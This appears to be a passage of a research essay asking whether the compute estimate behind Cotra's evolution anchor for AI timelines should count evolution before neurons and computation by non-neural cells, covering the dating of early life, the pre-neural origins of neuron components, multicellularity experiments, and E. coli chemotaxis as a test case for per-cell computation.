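# Should evolution before neurons, and computation outside neurons, count in estimates of the compute that produced intelligence?

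## The count of computation by nervous systems and what it omits

The evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, takes about as much computation as evolution used to produce human intelligence. The usual estimate of evolution's computation is a neural tally, the sum of the computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons. It comes to about 10^41 operations.

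However, life had existed for some three billion years before any animal had a neuron, and cells of every type sense and respond to their surroundings. If that activity is also computation, a count limited to nervous systems omits part of the total. People disagree about whether the omitted part belongs in an estimate of the compute needed to develop AI, which is a separate question from how large it is.

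These estimates measure total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer, such as adding two numbers. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed.

The figure of 10^41 FLOP comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Because nobody had trained one, Cotra used six biological quantities for comparison. The smallest is the computation that one human brain performs while growing up, which is 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. The largest, the evolution anchor, is seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. As Cotra explained in Daniel Filan's interview *Forecasting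 Transformative AI* (2021), the low figure applies if researchers could write down the learning algorithm a baby is born with, and the high figure applies if they would first have to redo the search that found it.

This makes the evolution anchor useful mainly as a soft upper bound, a level of computation that would very probably be enough. Cotra put the chance that this much computation or less would suffice at about 90 percent, but thought it much less likely that training would need that much. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the whole framework as a way to set bounds, and treats a repeat of all the computation in animal history as an extreme case. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses "soft upper bound" more broadly, for the idea of reaching transformative AI by training one enormous model. In either sense, a bound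 that leaves out some of the computation may be too low.

### How the sum works

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the amount of computation going on in nervous systems at a typical moment.

To estimate the time, she reasoned that the first nervous systems should be about as old as animals, since virtually all animals have neurons. She took a date of roughly 600 million years ago from an online database of when groups of organisms diverged. Six hundred million years is about 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

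For the rate, she needed a typical animal and chose the nematode, a tiny worm. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections across which neurons signal to one another. Cotra assumed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. This fits the rule of thumb for the human brain that she gave to Filan, in which a synapse fires about once a second and each firing is worth one to ten FLOP. The whole sum is then:

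10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Nematodes can stand in for every animal that ever lived because tiny animals account for most of the computation over evolutionary time. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10^25. But the human population has been this large for only a small fraction of that time, while populations of tiny animals have probably stayed about the same size throughout.

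The estimate is rough, and Cotra wrote that she had not investigated its inputs very thoroughly. She gives different values for some of them. Her report puts the period at about 600 million years in one place and about 1 billion in another, and in the interview she used 1.2 billion. One passage puts the ancestors' computation at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25. Each of these differences changes the total by less than an order of magnitude, but the nematode population could change it by more, since its range spans two orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast, gives the total as 10^45 instead of Cotra's 10^41.

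### What the sum leaves out

The count of computation by nervous systems omits pre-neural evolution, the period from the origin of life to the first neurons. It also omits non-neural computation, the signal processing by cells other than neurons, in every period including the present. For example, Cotra's sum includes the activity of a nematode's synapses but not the signal processing in its gut, its skin or the bacteria it eats.

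| | Neurons | All other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first neurons | None existed | Not counted |
| Since the first neurons | Counted, about 10^41 FLOP | Not counted |

The two omissions overlap, because all computation before neurons was non-neural. An estimate of non-neural computation over the whole history of life already includes the period before neurons, so adding that period separately would count it twice.

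Cotra told Filan, "You could go even further back but I don't." Her report mentions two reasons the sum might be too low. It might need to include the evolution of "precursors to true neurons", and for early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

She raised these possibilities while explaining why she had centred her probability distribution on 10^41 and not lower. Engineers could probably improve on evolution in simple ways, for example by using smaller populations or by measuring more cleanly which individuals do well, which would lower the estimate. She left the distribution alone partly because correcting the possible undercount would raise the estimate, and she called this "an easy fudge". She also left it alone because she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other and wanted to keep the report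 simple. A large downward shift would also have put the evolution anchor below her estimate for training a brain-sized network on very long tasks, about 10^38 FLOP, which seemed to her to go against the spirit of the hypothesis. Finally, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that AI would need more computation than evolution did.

Assuming that the savings from improving on evolution offset the computation missing from the sum is a reasonable stopgap, but it works only if the two are about the same size. Cotra said the savings could shift the estimate by multiple orders of magnitude, but gave no figure for the missing computation.

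### When life, complex cells and neurons appeared

The length of the pre-neural period depends on when life began and when neurons first appeared, and both dates are uncertain. The last common ancestor of everything alive today lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion, according to *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*. That estimate comes from a molecular clock, which uses dated fossils to convert genetic differences into years. Life must have begun earlier, by an unknown margin, because this ancestor had genes for around 2,600 proteins, comparable to modern bacteria, and lived among other microbes. The evidence in rocks is harder to read. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, cautions that interpretations of it must allow for non-biological influences. A more cautious round number for the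 start of life is 3.8 billion years ago.

Eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, took more than a billion years to evolve. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, find that the eukaryotic lineage split from its closest known relatives among the archaea, a group of single-celled organisms without nuclei, between 3.05 and 2.79 billion years ago. They date the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, date the same ancestor to about 1.78 billion years ago, or about 2.05 billion if they include one disputed fossil. Simple multicellular forms appear in the fossil record by about 1.64 billion years ago, and *Bangiomorpha*, widely accepted as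 a red alga, appears at 1.05 billion. Dates this old are imprecise because usable fossils of single-celled organisms from more than a billion years ago are rare, according to *Challenges in Assembling the Dated Tree of Life*.

The date of the first neurons depends in part on the age of animals, which researchers dispute. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) puts the origin of animals at 599 to 590 million years ago, and that of eumetazoans, the branch that includes jellyfish, insects and humans, at 587 to 580 million. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) favors 800 to 700 million years ago for animals, with central estimates of 745 to 709 million for eumetazoans.

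Much of the difference comes from the oldest possible date assumed for eumetazoans. A molecular clock needs such a limit, and researchers take it from rocks that ought to have preserved the group's fossils but contain none. Carlisle and colleagues used the Weng'an fossil beds in China, which are about 587 million years old. Lole Durbin and colleagues later studied a Mongolian deposit with similar fossils and preservation. It also contains no definite animals, even though it formed about 550 to 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals at Weng'an is therefore weak evidence that they had not yet evolved. This undermines the younger date but does not prove the older one.

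Biologists also disagree about which animals had neurons first. Sponges and placozoans (small, flat, very simple animals) have none, while the neurons of cnidarians, such as jellyfish, and of bilaterians, such as worms and humans, almost certainly share an origin, according to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* therefore places the first neurons in the common ancestor of those two groups. But comb jellies also have neurons, and recent evidence puts them on the earliest branch of the animal tree. Biologists debate whether neurons evolved separately in comb jellies or the ancestor of all animals had them and sponges and placozoans lost them, according to *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores*. If the second explanation is right, neurons are as old as animals.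 *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* gives a later date, placing early nervous systems late in the Ediacaran period, which ended about 539 million years ago.

### Why the extra time matters little

These disputes hardly affect the neural tally. The table below keeps Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s fixed and changes only the starting date, to separate the effect of time from the effect of everything else. The rate is unrealistic for the earliest dates, since nothing like 10^21 worms was alive three billion years ago.

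| Start of the count | Seconds | Total at 10^25 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 580 million years ago (young date for eumetazoans) | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^41 |
| 600 million years ago (Cotra's report) | 1.9 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^41 |
| 800 million years ago (old date for animals) | 2.5 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^41 |
| 1.2 billion years ago (Cotra's interview) | 3.8 × 10^16 | 3.8 × 10^41 |
| 3.8 billion years ago (cautious date for life) | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^42 |
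| 4.33 billion years ago (oldest date for the last common ancestor) | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^42 |

Extending the period from 600 million years to 3.8 billion multiplies the total by about six, which is less than one order of magnitude. (Comparing 1.2 × 10^42 with Cotra's rounded 10^41 gives a factor of twelve, but rounding accounts for a factor of about two.) The number of nematodes is uncertain by a far larger factor.

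Pre-neural evolution would raise the total a thousandfold only if the cells of that time performed about 190 times as many operations per second as Cotra assigns to all nervous systems combined. Whether they did depends on how many cells there were and on what counts as an operation inside a cell.

### Three meanings of cost

The answer also depends on what the total is supposed to measure. The neural count measures work performed, which for evolution means the operations that living things carried out, under a stated definition of an operation. Similarly, if a baker bakes 3,000 loaves over ten years while developing a good sourdough, the work performed is all 3,000 loaves.

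Replay compute is the computation needed to simulate a stretch of evolution closely enough to get the same result. It can be more than the computation the organisms performed, because a simulation also has to supply the surroundings that affected which of them survived and reproduced. It can also be less, if much of the detail made no difference to the outcome.

A discussion under *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the compute needed to replay evolution can vary with the detail of the simulated environment. One commenter allowed 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, less than half of Cotra's total for nervous systems. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is roughly one high-end graphics card for every ten-by-ten-metre square, which the commenter thought was probably enough. Simulating detailed surroundings for each worm would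 add about seven orders of magnitude. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered that much, and another participant doubted that the world could be divided so neatly into squares. Nobody in the exchange had a firm estimate of how much detail evolution needs.

An engineer who starts from existing computers and knowledge could skip some of the computation that evolution used. For some abilities, the part that can't be skipped is clearly small. Cotra notes that machine learning had already made substantial progress on recognising objects and controlling movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At the rate Cotra estimates, nervous systems together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second.

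Cotra's two caveats concern different quantities. The precursors to neurons performed work, so an estimate of their activity could be added directly to the neural total of 10^41. The computation needed to simulate an early animal's DNA is part of what a replay of evolution would require, so it doesn't belong in that total.

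## What evolution had built before the first neurons

Most of the parts of a neuron are older than neurons. By the time neurons appeared, cells had been making proteins for more than three billion years. Some cells had internal skeletons, channels that respond to voltage and machinery for releasing chemicals, and some lived together in bodies. Cotra's count starts after these features had evolved.

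Biologists estimate the ages of traits that evolved before neurons mainly by comparing living organisms, because few of those traits left fossils. If two groups share a complicated protein, their last common ancestor probably had it too, which would make the protein at least as old as the split between them. For neurons, the most useful comparison is with choanoflagellates, single-celled organisms that live in water, eat bacteria and sometimes form small colonies. They are the closest living relatives of animals, and their lineage split off before today's animal groups separated from one another. A protein that choanoflagellates and animals share is therefore probably older than animals. Such comparisons can date a gene, but they can't establish its original function, which may have been different.

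### Proteins and the genetic code

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into a molecule called RNA. A large molecular machine called a ribosome then moves along the copy and adds one amino acid, a building block of proteins, for every three letters. The genetic code matches each group of three letters to an amino acid. Neurons depend on this system for almost everything, because their channels, receptors and enzymes are proteins, and a brain has to make new proteins to store lasting memories. Evolution also depends on it, because mutations mostly have their effects by changing a protein or how much of it a cell makes.

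All known organisms use the same genetic code, with small variations in a few lineages (*A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor*), and all cells have ribosomes (Weiss, Preiner and colleagues, 2018, *The last universal common ancestor*). The ancestor of everything alive today, which lived about 4.2 billion years ago, therefore almost certainly had both. Its genome was at least 2.5 million letters long and it already had an early immune system, according to *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*.

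Nobody knows how long evolution took to produce this ancestor. Every living thing descends from it, so comparing living things reveals little about what came before.

### The eukaryotic cell

A neuron is an extreme kind of eukaryotic cell. It can be a metre long, uses a lot of energy, and relies on thousands of genes. The last common ancestor of eukaryotes already had the features that make this possible, roughly a billion years before the first neurons.

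One of these features is an internal skeleton of protein filaments. Actin filaments help a cell hold its shape and move. Microtubules, which are thicker filaments made of tubulin, also serve as tracks for transporting material. Neurons use microtubules to move material along the axon, the long fibre that carries signals away from the cell body.

Kay and colleagues dated the cell's skeleton from gene duplications. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, one copy can take on a new job while the other keeps doing the old one, so the date of the duplication is the earliest possible date for the new job. They built dated family trees for 135 sets of genes and found that eukaryotic actins began to duplicate about 2.8 billion years ago, and tubulins between 2.8 and 2.2 billion years ago. They infer that cells had organised networks of microtubules by about 2.7 billion years ago. Eukaryotes inherited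 the basic filaments from archaea, so the proteins are older than these duplications.

A neuron gets its energy mainly from mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that came to live inside an archaeal cell. It spends much of this energy pumping ions (charged atoms) back across its membrane after sending a signal. Kay and colleagues estimate that the merger of the bacteria with their host was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and that the host already had an elaborate skeleton, internal compartments and the beginnings of a nucleus by then.

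That order of events is in dispute. *Eukaryogenesis*, a 2026 reply, accepts that Kay and colleagues may be right about it but objects that they infer too much from a single type of analysis. The disagreement is over whether cells could have become so complex without the extra energy that mitochondria provide. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, also from 2026, notes that biologists have found no eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria, although many lineages have lost them. This fits the idea that the merger set off the other changes, but it would also be true if earlier forms without mitochondria had died out. Either way, the complete cell existed by about 1.7 billion years ago, so the order matters more for whether eukaryotes were a lucky accident than for estimates of compute.

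Eukaryotes also evolved larger genomes. Gene duplication is much more frequent in eukaryotes than in bacteria and archaea, and Kay and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have been less likely to remove spare copies in eukaryotes. Even placozoans, among the simplest animals, have genomes of 87 to 105 million letters. Biologists consider those genomes compact, but they are about 35 to 42 times the minimum estimate for the genome of the last common ancestor of all life.

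### Electrical signals

Cells keep different concentrations of ions on the two sides of their outer membrane, which creates a voltage across it. A voltage-gated ion channel is a protein pore that opens when this voltage changes. Ions then flow through, which changes the voltage nearby and opens more channels, so a signal spreads along the membrane, called a nerve impulse when it happens in a neuron. When the impulse reaches the end of the axon, it opens calcium channels, and the calcium that enters triggers the release of a chemical transmitter.

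In animals, CaV2 calcium channels are the main trigger for transmitter release at fast synapses, and the closely related CaV1 channels drive muscle contraction. Both types arose by gene duplication very early in animal evolution, according to *Mint/X11 PDZ domains from non-bilaterian animals recognize and bind CaV2 calcium channel*. The wider family is older than animals. *Calcium Transport and Enrichment in Microorganisms* describes a yeast channel whose main component, Cch1, is related to the pore-forming part of voltage-gated calcium channels in mammals. Because yeasts are fungi, the common ancestor of fungi and animals probably had a channel of this kind.

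Some cells also used electrical signals to coordinate with one another without neurons. For *Electrical signaling and coordinated behavior in the closest relative of animals*, Colgren and Burkhardt (2025) engineered a strain of the choanoflagellate *Salpingoeca rosetta* that let them watch calcium levels inside living cells. This species can form small, ball-shaped colonies called rosettes. Colgren told Lab Manager, in *Tiny Microbe Colonies Communicate to Coordinate Their Behavior*, that the cells in a rosette communicate, and that the signals control the colony's shape and the beating of its cilia, the hair-like structures that move water. Changing shape alters the flow of water around a colony, which affects how well it feeds.

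Much more distant organisms also signal electrically. Scientific American's *Bacteria Can Convey Electrical Messages the Same Way Neurons Do* reports evidence of this in bacteria. Venus flytraps and glass sponges, which have no neurons, also transmit electrical signals. Either the ability is extremely old or cells with ion channels evolve it fairly easily.

### Releasing a chemical signal

Neurons store transmitters in vesicles, which are small bubbles of membrane. A protein on the vesicle, synaptobrevin, binds tightly to two proteins on the cell's outer membrane, syntaxin and SNAP-25. These three proteins belong to a family called SNAREs. Their binding pulls the two membranes together until they fuse and the vesicle empties into the gap between the cells. Another protein, synaptotagmin, detects calcium and triggers the release within a fraction of a millisecond of a nerve impulse.

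Long before there were synapses, cells used SNARE proteins to move material between their internal compartments. Kay and colleagues estimate that one gene in the family duplicated between 2.83 and 2.38 billion years ago.

To find out how much more of the machinery is older than animals, Göhde, Naumann and colleagues (2021), in *Choanoflagellates and the ancestry of neurosecretory vesicles*, searched for 28 proteins from neurons' vesicles in 13 species, including animals with neurons, animals without them, choanoflagellates and fungi. Of the 28 proteins, 17 also occur in single-celled relatives of animals. SNAREs for secretion turned up in every species. The search found synaptotagmin 1, the calcium sensor that neurons use to time the release of vesicle contents, only in animals, which suggests that cells could release vesicle contents well before they had this sensor.

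Some proteins have a more complicated history. The proteins that load acetylcholine and dopamine-like transmitters into vesicles were found in bilaterians and some fungi, but in none of the groups between them. Several lineages may have lost the genes, or the fungal versions may do something else.

Göhde and colleagues also used images of very thin slices to reconstruct one cell of the choanoflagellate *Monosiga brevicollis* in three dimensions. They counted 163 vesicles of five types, some of them concentrated near one end of the cell. In *S. rosetta*, an antibody that sticks to synaptobrevin showed up mostly at the end with the flagellum (the whip-like tail), and more faintly at the opposite end. This resembles the way a neuron sends vesicles to a particular part of the cell. However, they found no synaptobrevin where neighbouring cells in a colony touch, so there is no sign that these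 vesicles carry signals across these contacts, as vesicles do at a synapse.

### Receiving a chemical signal

Cells detect chemical signals with receptors, proteins that bind a signalling molecule and set off a change in the cell. Many receptors do this through a second messenger, a small molecule inside the cell that alters the activity of many proteins. In brains, dopamine and most neuropeptides (short protein fragments that act as signals) work this way. These signals are slower than those at fast synapses, but they last longer and can reach many cells.

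Cyclic AMP, a common second messenger in neurons, also carries signals between the cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* when they gather into a group. Sponges, which have no neurons, contract to control the water flowing through them, and they coordinate these contractions with ATP and glutamate (*ATP and glutamate coordinate contractions in the freshwater sponge Ephydatia muelleri*, 2025). Glutamate is also the main excitatory transmitter in the human brain.

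Some neuropeptides are also older than animals. Cells make neuropeptides by cutting them from longer proteins called precursors. Yañez-Guerra, Thiel and Jékely (2022), in *Premetazoan Origin of Neuropeptide Signaling*, found two such precursors, phoenixin and nesfatin, in both animals and the choanoflagellate *S. rosetta*. The sites where animal cells cut phoenixin are also present in the *S. rosetta* version, which suggests that *S. rosetta* processes the protein in a similar way. An enzyme that carries out a final step in making animal neuropeptides also occurs in a green alga, according to *The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems*.

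*Marine flatworms as windows into the evolution of bilaterian neuropeptide signalling* (2026) concludes from findings like these that neuropeptide signalling worked before neurons existed. That conclusion is premature for choanoflagellates. As *What is it like to be a choanoflagellate?* points out, nobody yet knows what the two precursors do in choanoflagellates. The evidence from placozoans is much better, because their peptides control their behaviour.

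Many vertebrate synapses have a dense platform of proteins on the receiving side that holds the receptors in place and links them to the rest of the cell. *The backbone of the post-synaptic density originated in a unicellular ancestor* (Alié and Manuel, 2010) traced the core of this platform to the common ancestor of choanoflagellates and animals. That ancestor was single-celled and had no synapses, so it must have used these proteins for something else.

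### Living as a group of cells

A nervous system needs a body of many cells that stay attached and divide up the work. Cell adhesion holds tissues together and keeps the two sides of a synapse aligned. Plants, fungi and animals became multicellular independently, according to *Actomyosin organelle functions of SPIRE actin nucleators precede animal evolution*. Evolutionary biologist William Ratcliff told The New York Times in 2012 that multicellularity has evolved at least 25 times. Fossils of simple multicellular organisms date from about 1.63 billion years ago, long before animals.

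In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) tested how hard the first step is by making it happen in a laboratory. They started with ten identical populations of single-celled baker's yeast. Each day, each population grew to about a billion cells in a tube of liquid. The researchers then gave the cells a short time to sink and moved only those at the bottom to a fresh tube. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to survive.

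After 60 daily transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. They form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after dividing, so nearly all cells in a cluster are genetically identical and have little to gain by competing with one another. The clusters reproduce by shedding smaller clusters, which have to grow before they can reproduce. They had a 34 percent advantage over single cells when the researchers selected for sinking, but seemed to do about 10 percent worse without that selection.

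A simple division of labour evolved too. As the clusters became larger, more of their cells killed themselves, and the dead cells formed weak points where a branch could break off. At first, a new cluster was about 40 percent of its parent's size, but by the end of the experiment it was less than 20 percent. Smaller offspring grow faster, and a parent can make more of them.

This first step took very little evolution. A billion cells a day for 60 days is about 6 × 10^10 cells per population, ten orders of magnitude fewer than the nematodes Cotra assumes are alive at any one time. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that a single mutation, the loss of the gene *ACE2*, is enough to produce snowflake yeast, which can evolve in as little as a week.

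Yeast might be an unusually easy case, because many other fungi are multicellular and yeast may have inherited useful genes from multicellular ancestors. But experiments on other organisms have also worked:

- In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, a yeast species separated from baker's yeast by about 100 million years of evolution formed clusters in all ten populations within about 70 generations. Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024), in *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution*, later traced this to mutations in *ACE2* or in another gene, *AIM44*.
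- Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019), in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, exposed a single-celled green alga to a predator that filters its food from the water. Two of five populations evolved multicellular structures within about 750 generations.
- *Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity* describes an experiment that selected *E. coli* bacteria for visible clusters over 50 days.

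The alga is the most informative of these cases because predation is a more natural selection pressure than centrifugation. Fewer than half of the alga's populations became multicellular.

A longer experiment began in 2018, with yeast that already formed snowflakes because the researchers had deleted *ACE2*. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, report the first 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. They kept 15 populations, five for each of three ways of getting energy, and selected all of them for larger size. In the five populations that couldn't use oxygen, the clusters became visible to the naked eye. Their average radius grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, about a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and a typical cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000. Their cells became longer and their branches tangled together, so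 a cluster stayed in one piece even when some bonds between cells broke. The evolved clusters were as strong and tough as wood, although their ancestors had been weaker than gelatin. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because too little oxygen reaches the middle of a large cluster.

*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the experiment's populations. In all ten, yeast with twice the normal amount of DNA took over within the first 100 days and were still dominant at day 1,000, after about 5,000 generations. The extra DNA makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters bigger. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) found that large clusters can feed their inner cells without a circulatory system, because their metabolism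 sets the surrounding liquid in motion and this brings in enough food.

These experiments began with eukaryotic cells that already had sophisticated ways of dividing, sticking together and dying. Five thousand generations of strong selection for size produced large clumps with little specialisation and nothing like a muscle or a nerve. The experiments show that groups of cells evolve easily, but they provide much less evidence about how hard it is to evolve a body with many types of cell.

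### Making different types of cell

An animal's cells have nearly the same DNA but use different parts of it. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA near a gene and raise or lower its activity. Some of them control the genes for other transcription factors, forming gene networks. These networks are a form of computation, and they can keep one cell a neuron and its neighbour a skin cell. Without this kind of control, a body could not make neurons in the right places or make many kinds of them.

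Single-celled organisms also switch genes on and off to change form. *S. rosetta*, for example, can live as a single cell, in a chain or in a rosette. *The evolution of multicellularity and cell differentiation symposium*, from 2024, describes the hypothesis that animal cell types began as such life stages. On this view, forms that an ancestor had taken one after another came to exist together in one body.

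Placozoans provide the most detailed evidence about how the neuron's gene programme evolved. These animals are about a millimetre across and have no neurons, but they glide, contract and feed in a coordinated way. Some of their cells release peptides that drift to other cells. Particular peptides make the animal contract or let go of a surface, or change how its cilia beat.

*Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* (Najle, Grau-Bové and colleagues, 2023) measured which genes were active in more than 65,000 individual cells from four kinds of placozoan. It found 14 types of peptide-secreting cell, which made up 11 to 17 percent of the cells but about two thirds of the cell types.

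The peptide-secreting cells resemble neurons in several ways. They switch on most of the known genes for the sending side of a synapse, including those for SNAREs and certain calcium channels. A typical type has 34 transcription factors specific to it, compared with 6 for other placozoan cell types. The combination always includes a homeobox gene, much as in nematode neurons.

The peptide-secreting cells of placozoans seem to develop in a similar way to neurons. In many animals, a signalling system called Notch helps determine which cells in a layer become neurons. When Najle and colleagues treated placozoans with drugs that block Notch, the number of cells developing into peptide-secreting cells rose. Similar drugs make sea anemones produce more neurons.

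But the cells lack axons and synapses, and they use very few ion channels. Placozoans have most of the genes for the receiving side of a synapse, according to *Lim homeobox genes in the Ctenophore Mnemiopsis leidyi*, yet Najle and colleagues found no cell type that switches them on together. Besides producing the genes, evolution had to change their regulation so that one cell would use them all at once.

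Comparing these cells with the neurons of other animals allowed Najle and colleagues to estimate when the gene programme grew:

- The common ancestor of placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians had 162 of the genes active in its peptide-secreting or neuron-like cells. Many of them help release chemical signals.
- The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians added 55, for the receiving side of the synapse, for long extensions such as axons, and for ion channels.
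- The common ancestor of bilaterians added another 48, many of them for more specialised synapses.

This fits the chemical brain hypothesis, which proposes that nervous systems began as networks of cells that signalled by releasing chemicals around them. Diffusion is fast enough in an animal a millimetre across but too slow in a large one, so larger bodies would have favoured cells that could deliver a signal directly to a distant target. *Placozoan secretory cell types implicated in feeding* (2025) describes where many of the animal's secretory cells are and what they look like, which researchers need to know before they can trace which cells signal to which.

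There are two reasons to be careful with this reconstruction. First, placozoans might have lost their neurons, as they would have if the ancestor of all animals had neurons, which some biologists think it did. Their peptide-secreting cells could then be remnants of neurons, and so poor evidence of what came before neurons. Second, the evidence from choanoflagellates doesn't have this problem, but it covers only the parts of the neuron, not the programme that assembles them.

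Comb jellies are the other reason. They have neurons, but Najle and colleagues found only 46 genes whose activity in comb jelly neurons or the neuron-like cells of sponges matched that in the corresponding cells of other animals, and few of those genes had much to do with neurons. *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons* (2022) found a much closer match among the genes for processing, releasing and breaking down peptides, and argues that peptide-based nervous systems have a single origin. Both findings could be right if animals inherited peptide signalling from a common ancestor and then evolved synapses and wiring more than once.

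### What happened once and what happened many times

Multicellular life evolved at least 25 times, and experimenters can produce its first stage in weeks. By contrast, all known organisms inherited one genetic code, and all known eukaryotes descend from one ancestor that already had the complete set of eukaryotic features. Neurons evolved once or twice, depending on whether comb jellies evolved theirs independently.

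If a step evolved several times independently, that is good evidence that it is easy for organisms that already have what it requires. A single origin is harder to interpret, because the step may have been very unlikely, the first organisms to take it may have outcompeted any later ones, or other lineages may have taken it and died out. The genetic code has another possible explanation. Changing the code alters almost every protein in a cell at once, so a lineage with a working code would rarely survive a switch to a different one.

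The table below sorts the innovations by what they contributed. A physical substrate is something a neuron is made of or runs on. A signalling component sends, carries or detects a signal. A method of building and varying bodies produces new cells and body plans for natural selection to act on. Some innovations fit more than one category, and the table gives the main one.

| Item | When it existed | Main evidence | What depends on it in a nervous system | Kind |
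|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic code and protein synthesis | By about 4.2 billion years ago | All known life shares it | Every protein in a neuron | Method of building and varying bodies |
| Internal skeleton | From about 2.8 billion years ago | Dated gene duplications | Axons and the transport of material along them | Physical substrate |
| Mitochondria | By about 2.2 billion years ago; order disputed | Dated gene duplications | Energy for pumping ions | Physical substrate |
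| Larger genomes with many duplicated genes | By about 1.7 billion years ago | Dated gene duplications | Specialised versions of channels and receptors | Method of building and varying bodies |
| Voltage-gated calcium channels | Before fungi and animals split | Related channel in yeast | Nerve impulses in some neurons; transmitter release | Signalling component |
| SNARE proteins for vesicle release | By 2.83 to 2.38 billion years ago | Dated gene duplications; found in fungi and choanoflagellates | Transmitter release | Signalling component |
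| Neuropeptide precursors | Before choanoflagellates and animals split | Two precursors in *S. rosetta* | Slow, widespread signals | Signalling component |
| Receptors and second messengers | Before animals | Cyclic AMP signalling in slime moulds | Response to dopamine and neuropeptides | Signalling component |
| Core proteins of the receiving side of synapses | Before choanoflagellates and animals split | Related genes in choanoflagellates | Holding receptors in place | Signalling component |
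| Cell adhesion and multicellular bodies | By about 1.63 billion years ago; later in animals | Fossils; laboratory evolution | Tissues and stable synapses | Method of building and varying bodies |
| Gene regulation that makes neuron-like cells | Probably before the neurons of cnidarians and bilaterians | Peptide-secreting cells in placozoans | Producing many kinds of neuron | Method of building and varying bodies |

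## Estimating the computation of a single cell

To add evolution before neurons to the estimate of neural computation, we need a figure in FLOP/s for a single cell that we can compare with the 10^4 FLOP/s Cotra assumed for a nematode. Cells don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the figure depends on how we convert what a cell does into operations. For a bacterium, it ranges from about 0.01 to more than 10^15 operations per second.

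The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the best cell to test these rules on. Biologists know almost every part of the system it uses for chemotaxis, which means sensing changes in a chemical's concentration and moving towards or away from it. The system may also resemble what early cells had. All the swimming bacteria and archaea that biologists have examined share a similar pathway, according to *Studying bacterial chemosensory array with CryoEM*. This suggests that the pathway is very old, although some lineages may have acquired it later by taking up genes from other microbes.

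### How *E. coli* finds food

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, they fly apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. The cell can't control that direction, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts towards food. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* calls this a biased random walk.

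A larger animal could compare the smell on its left with the smell on its right. A bacterium is too small for that, because random jostling by water molecules turns it around before it could measure a reliable difference between its two ends, as Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains. Instead, it compares the concentration now with the concentration over the previous few seconds. The signal passes through the cell in four steps:

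1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate. Thousands of receptors sit together in an array, usually at one end of the cell.
2. The receptors control CheA, an enzyme attached to them inside the cell. CheA is a kinase, which means that it attaches phosphate groups to proteins. When the receptors bind an attractant, CheA becomes less active.
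3. CheA passes phosphate to a small messenger protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate drifts to the motors that turn the flagella and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
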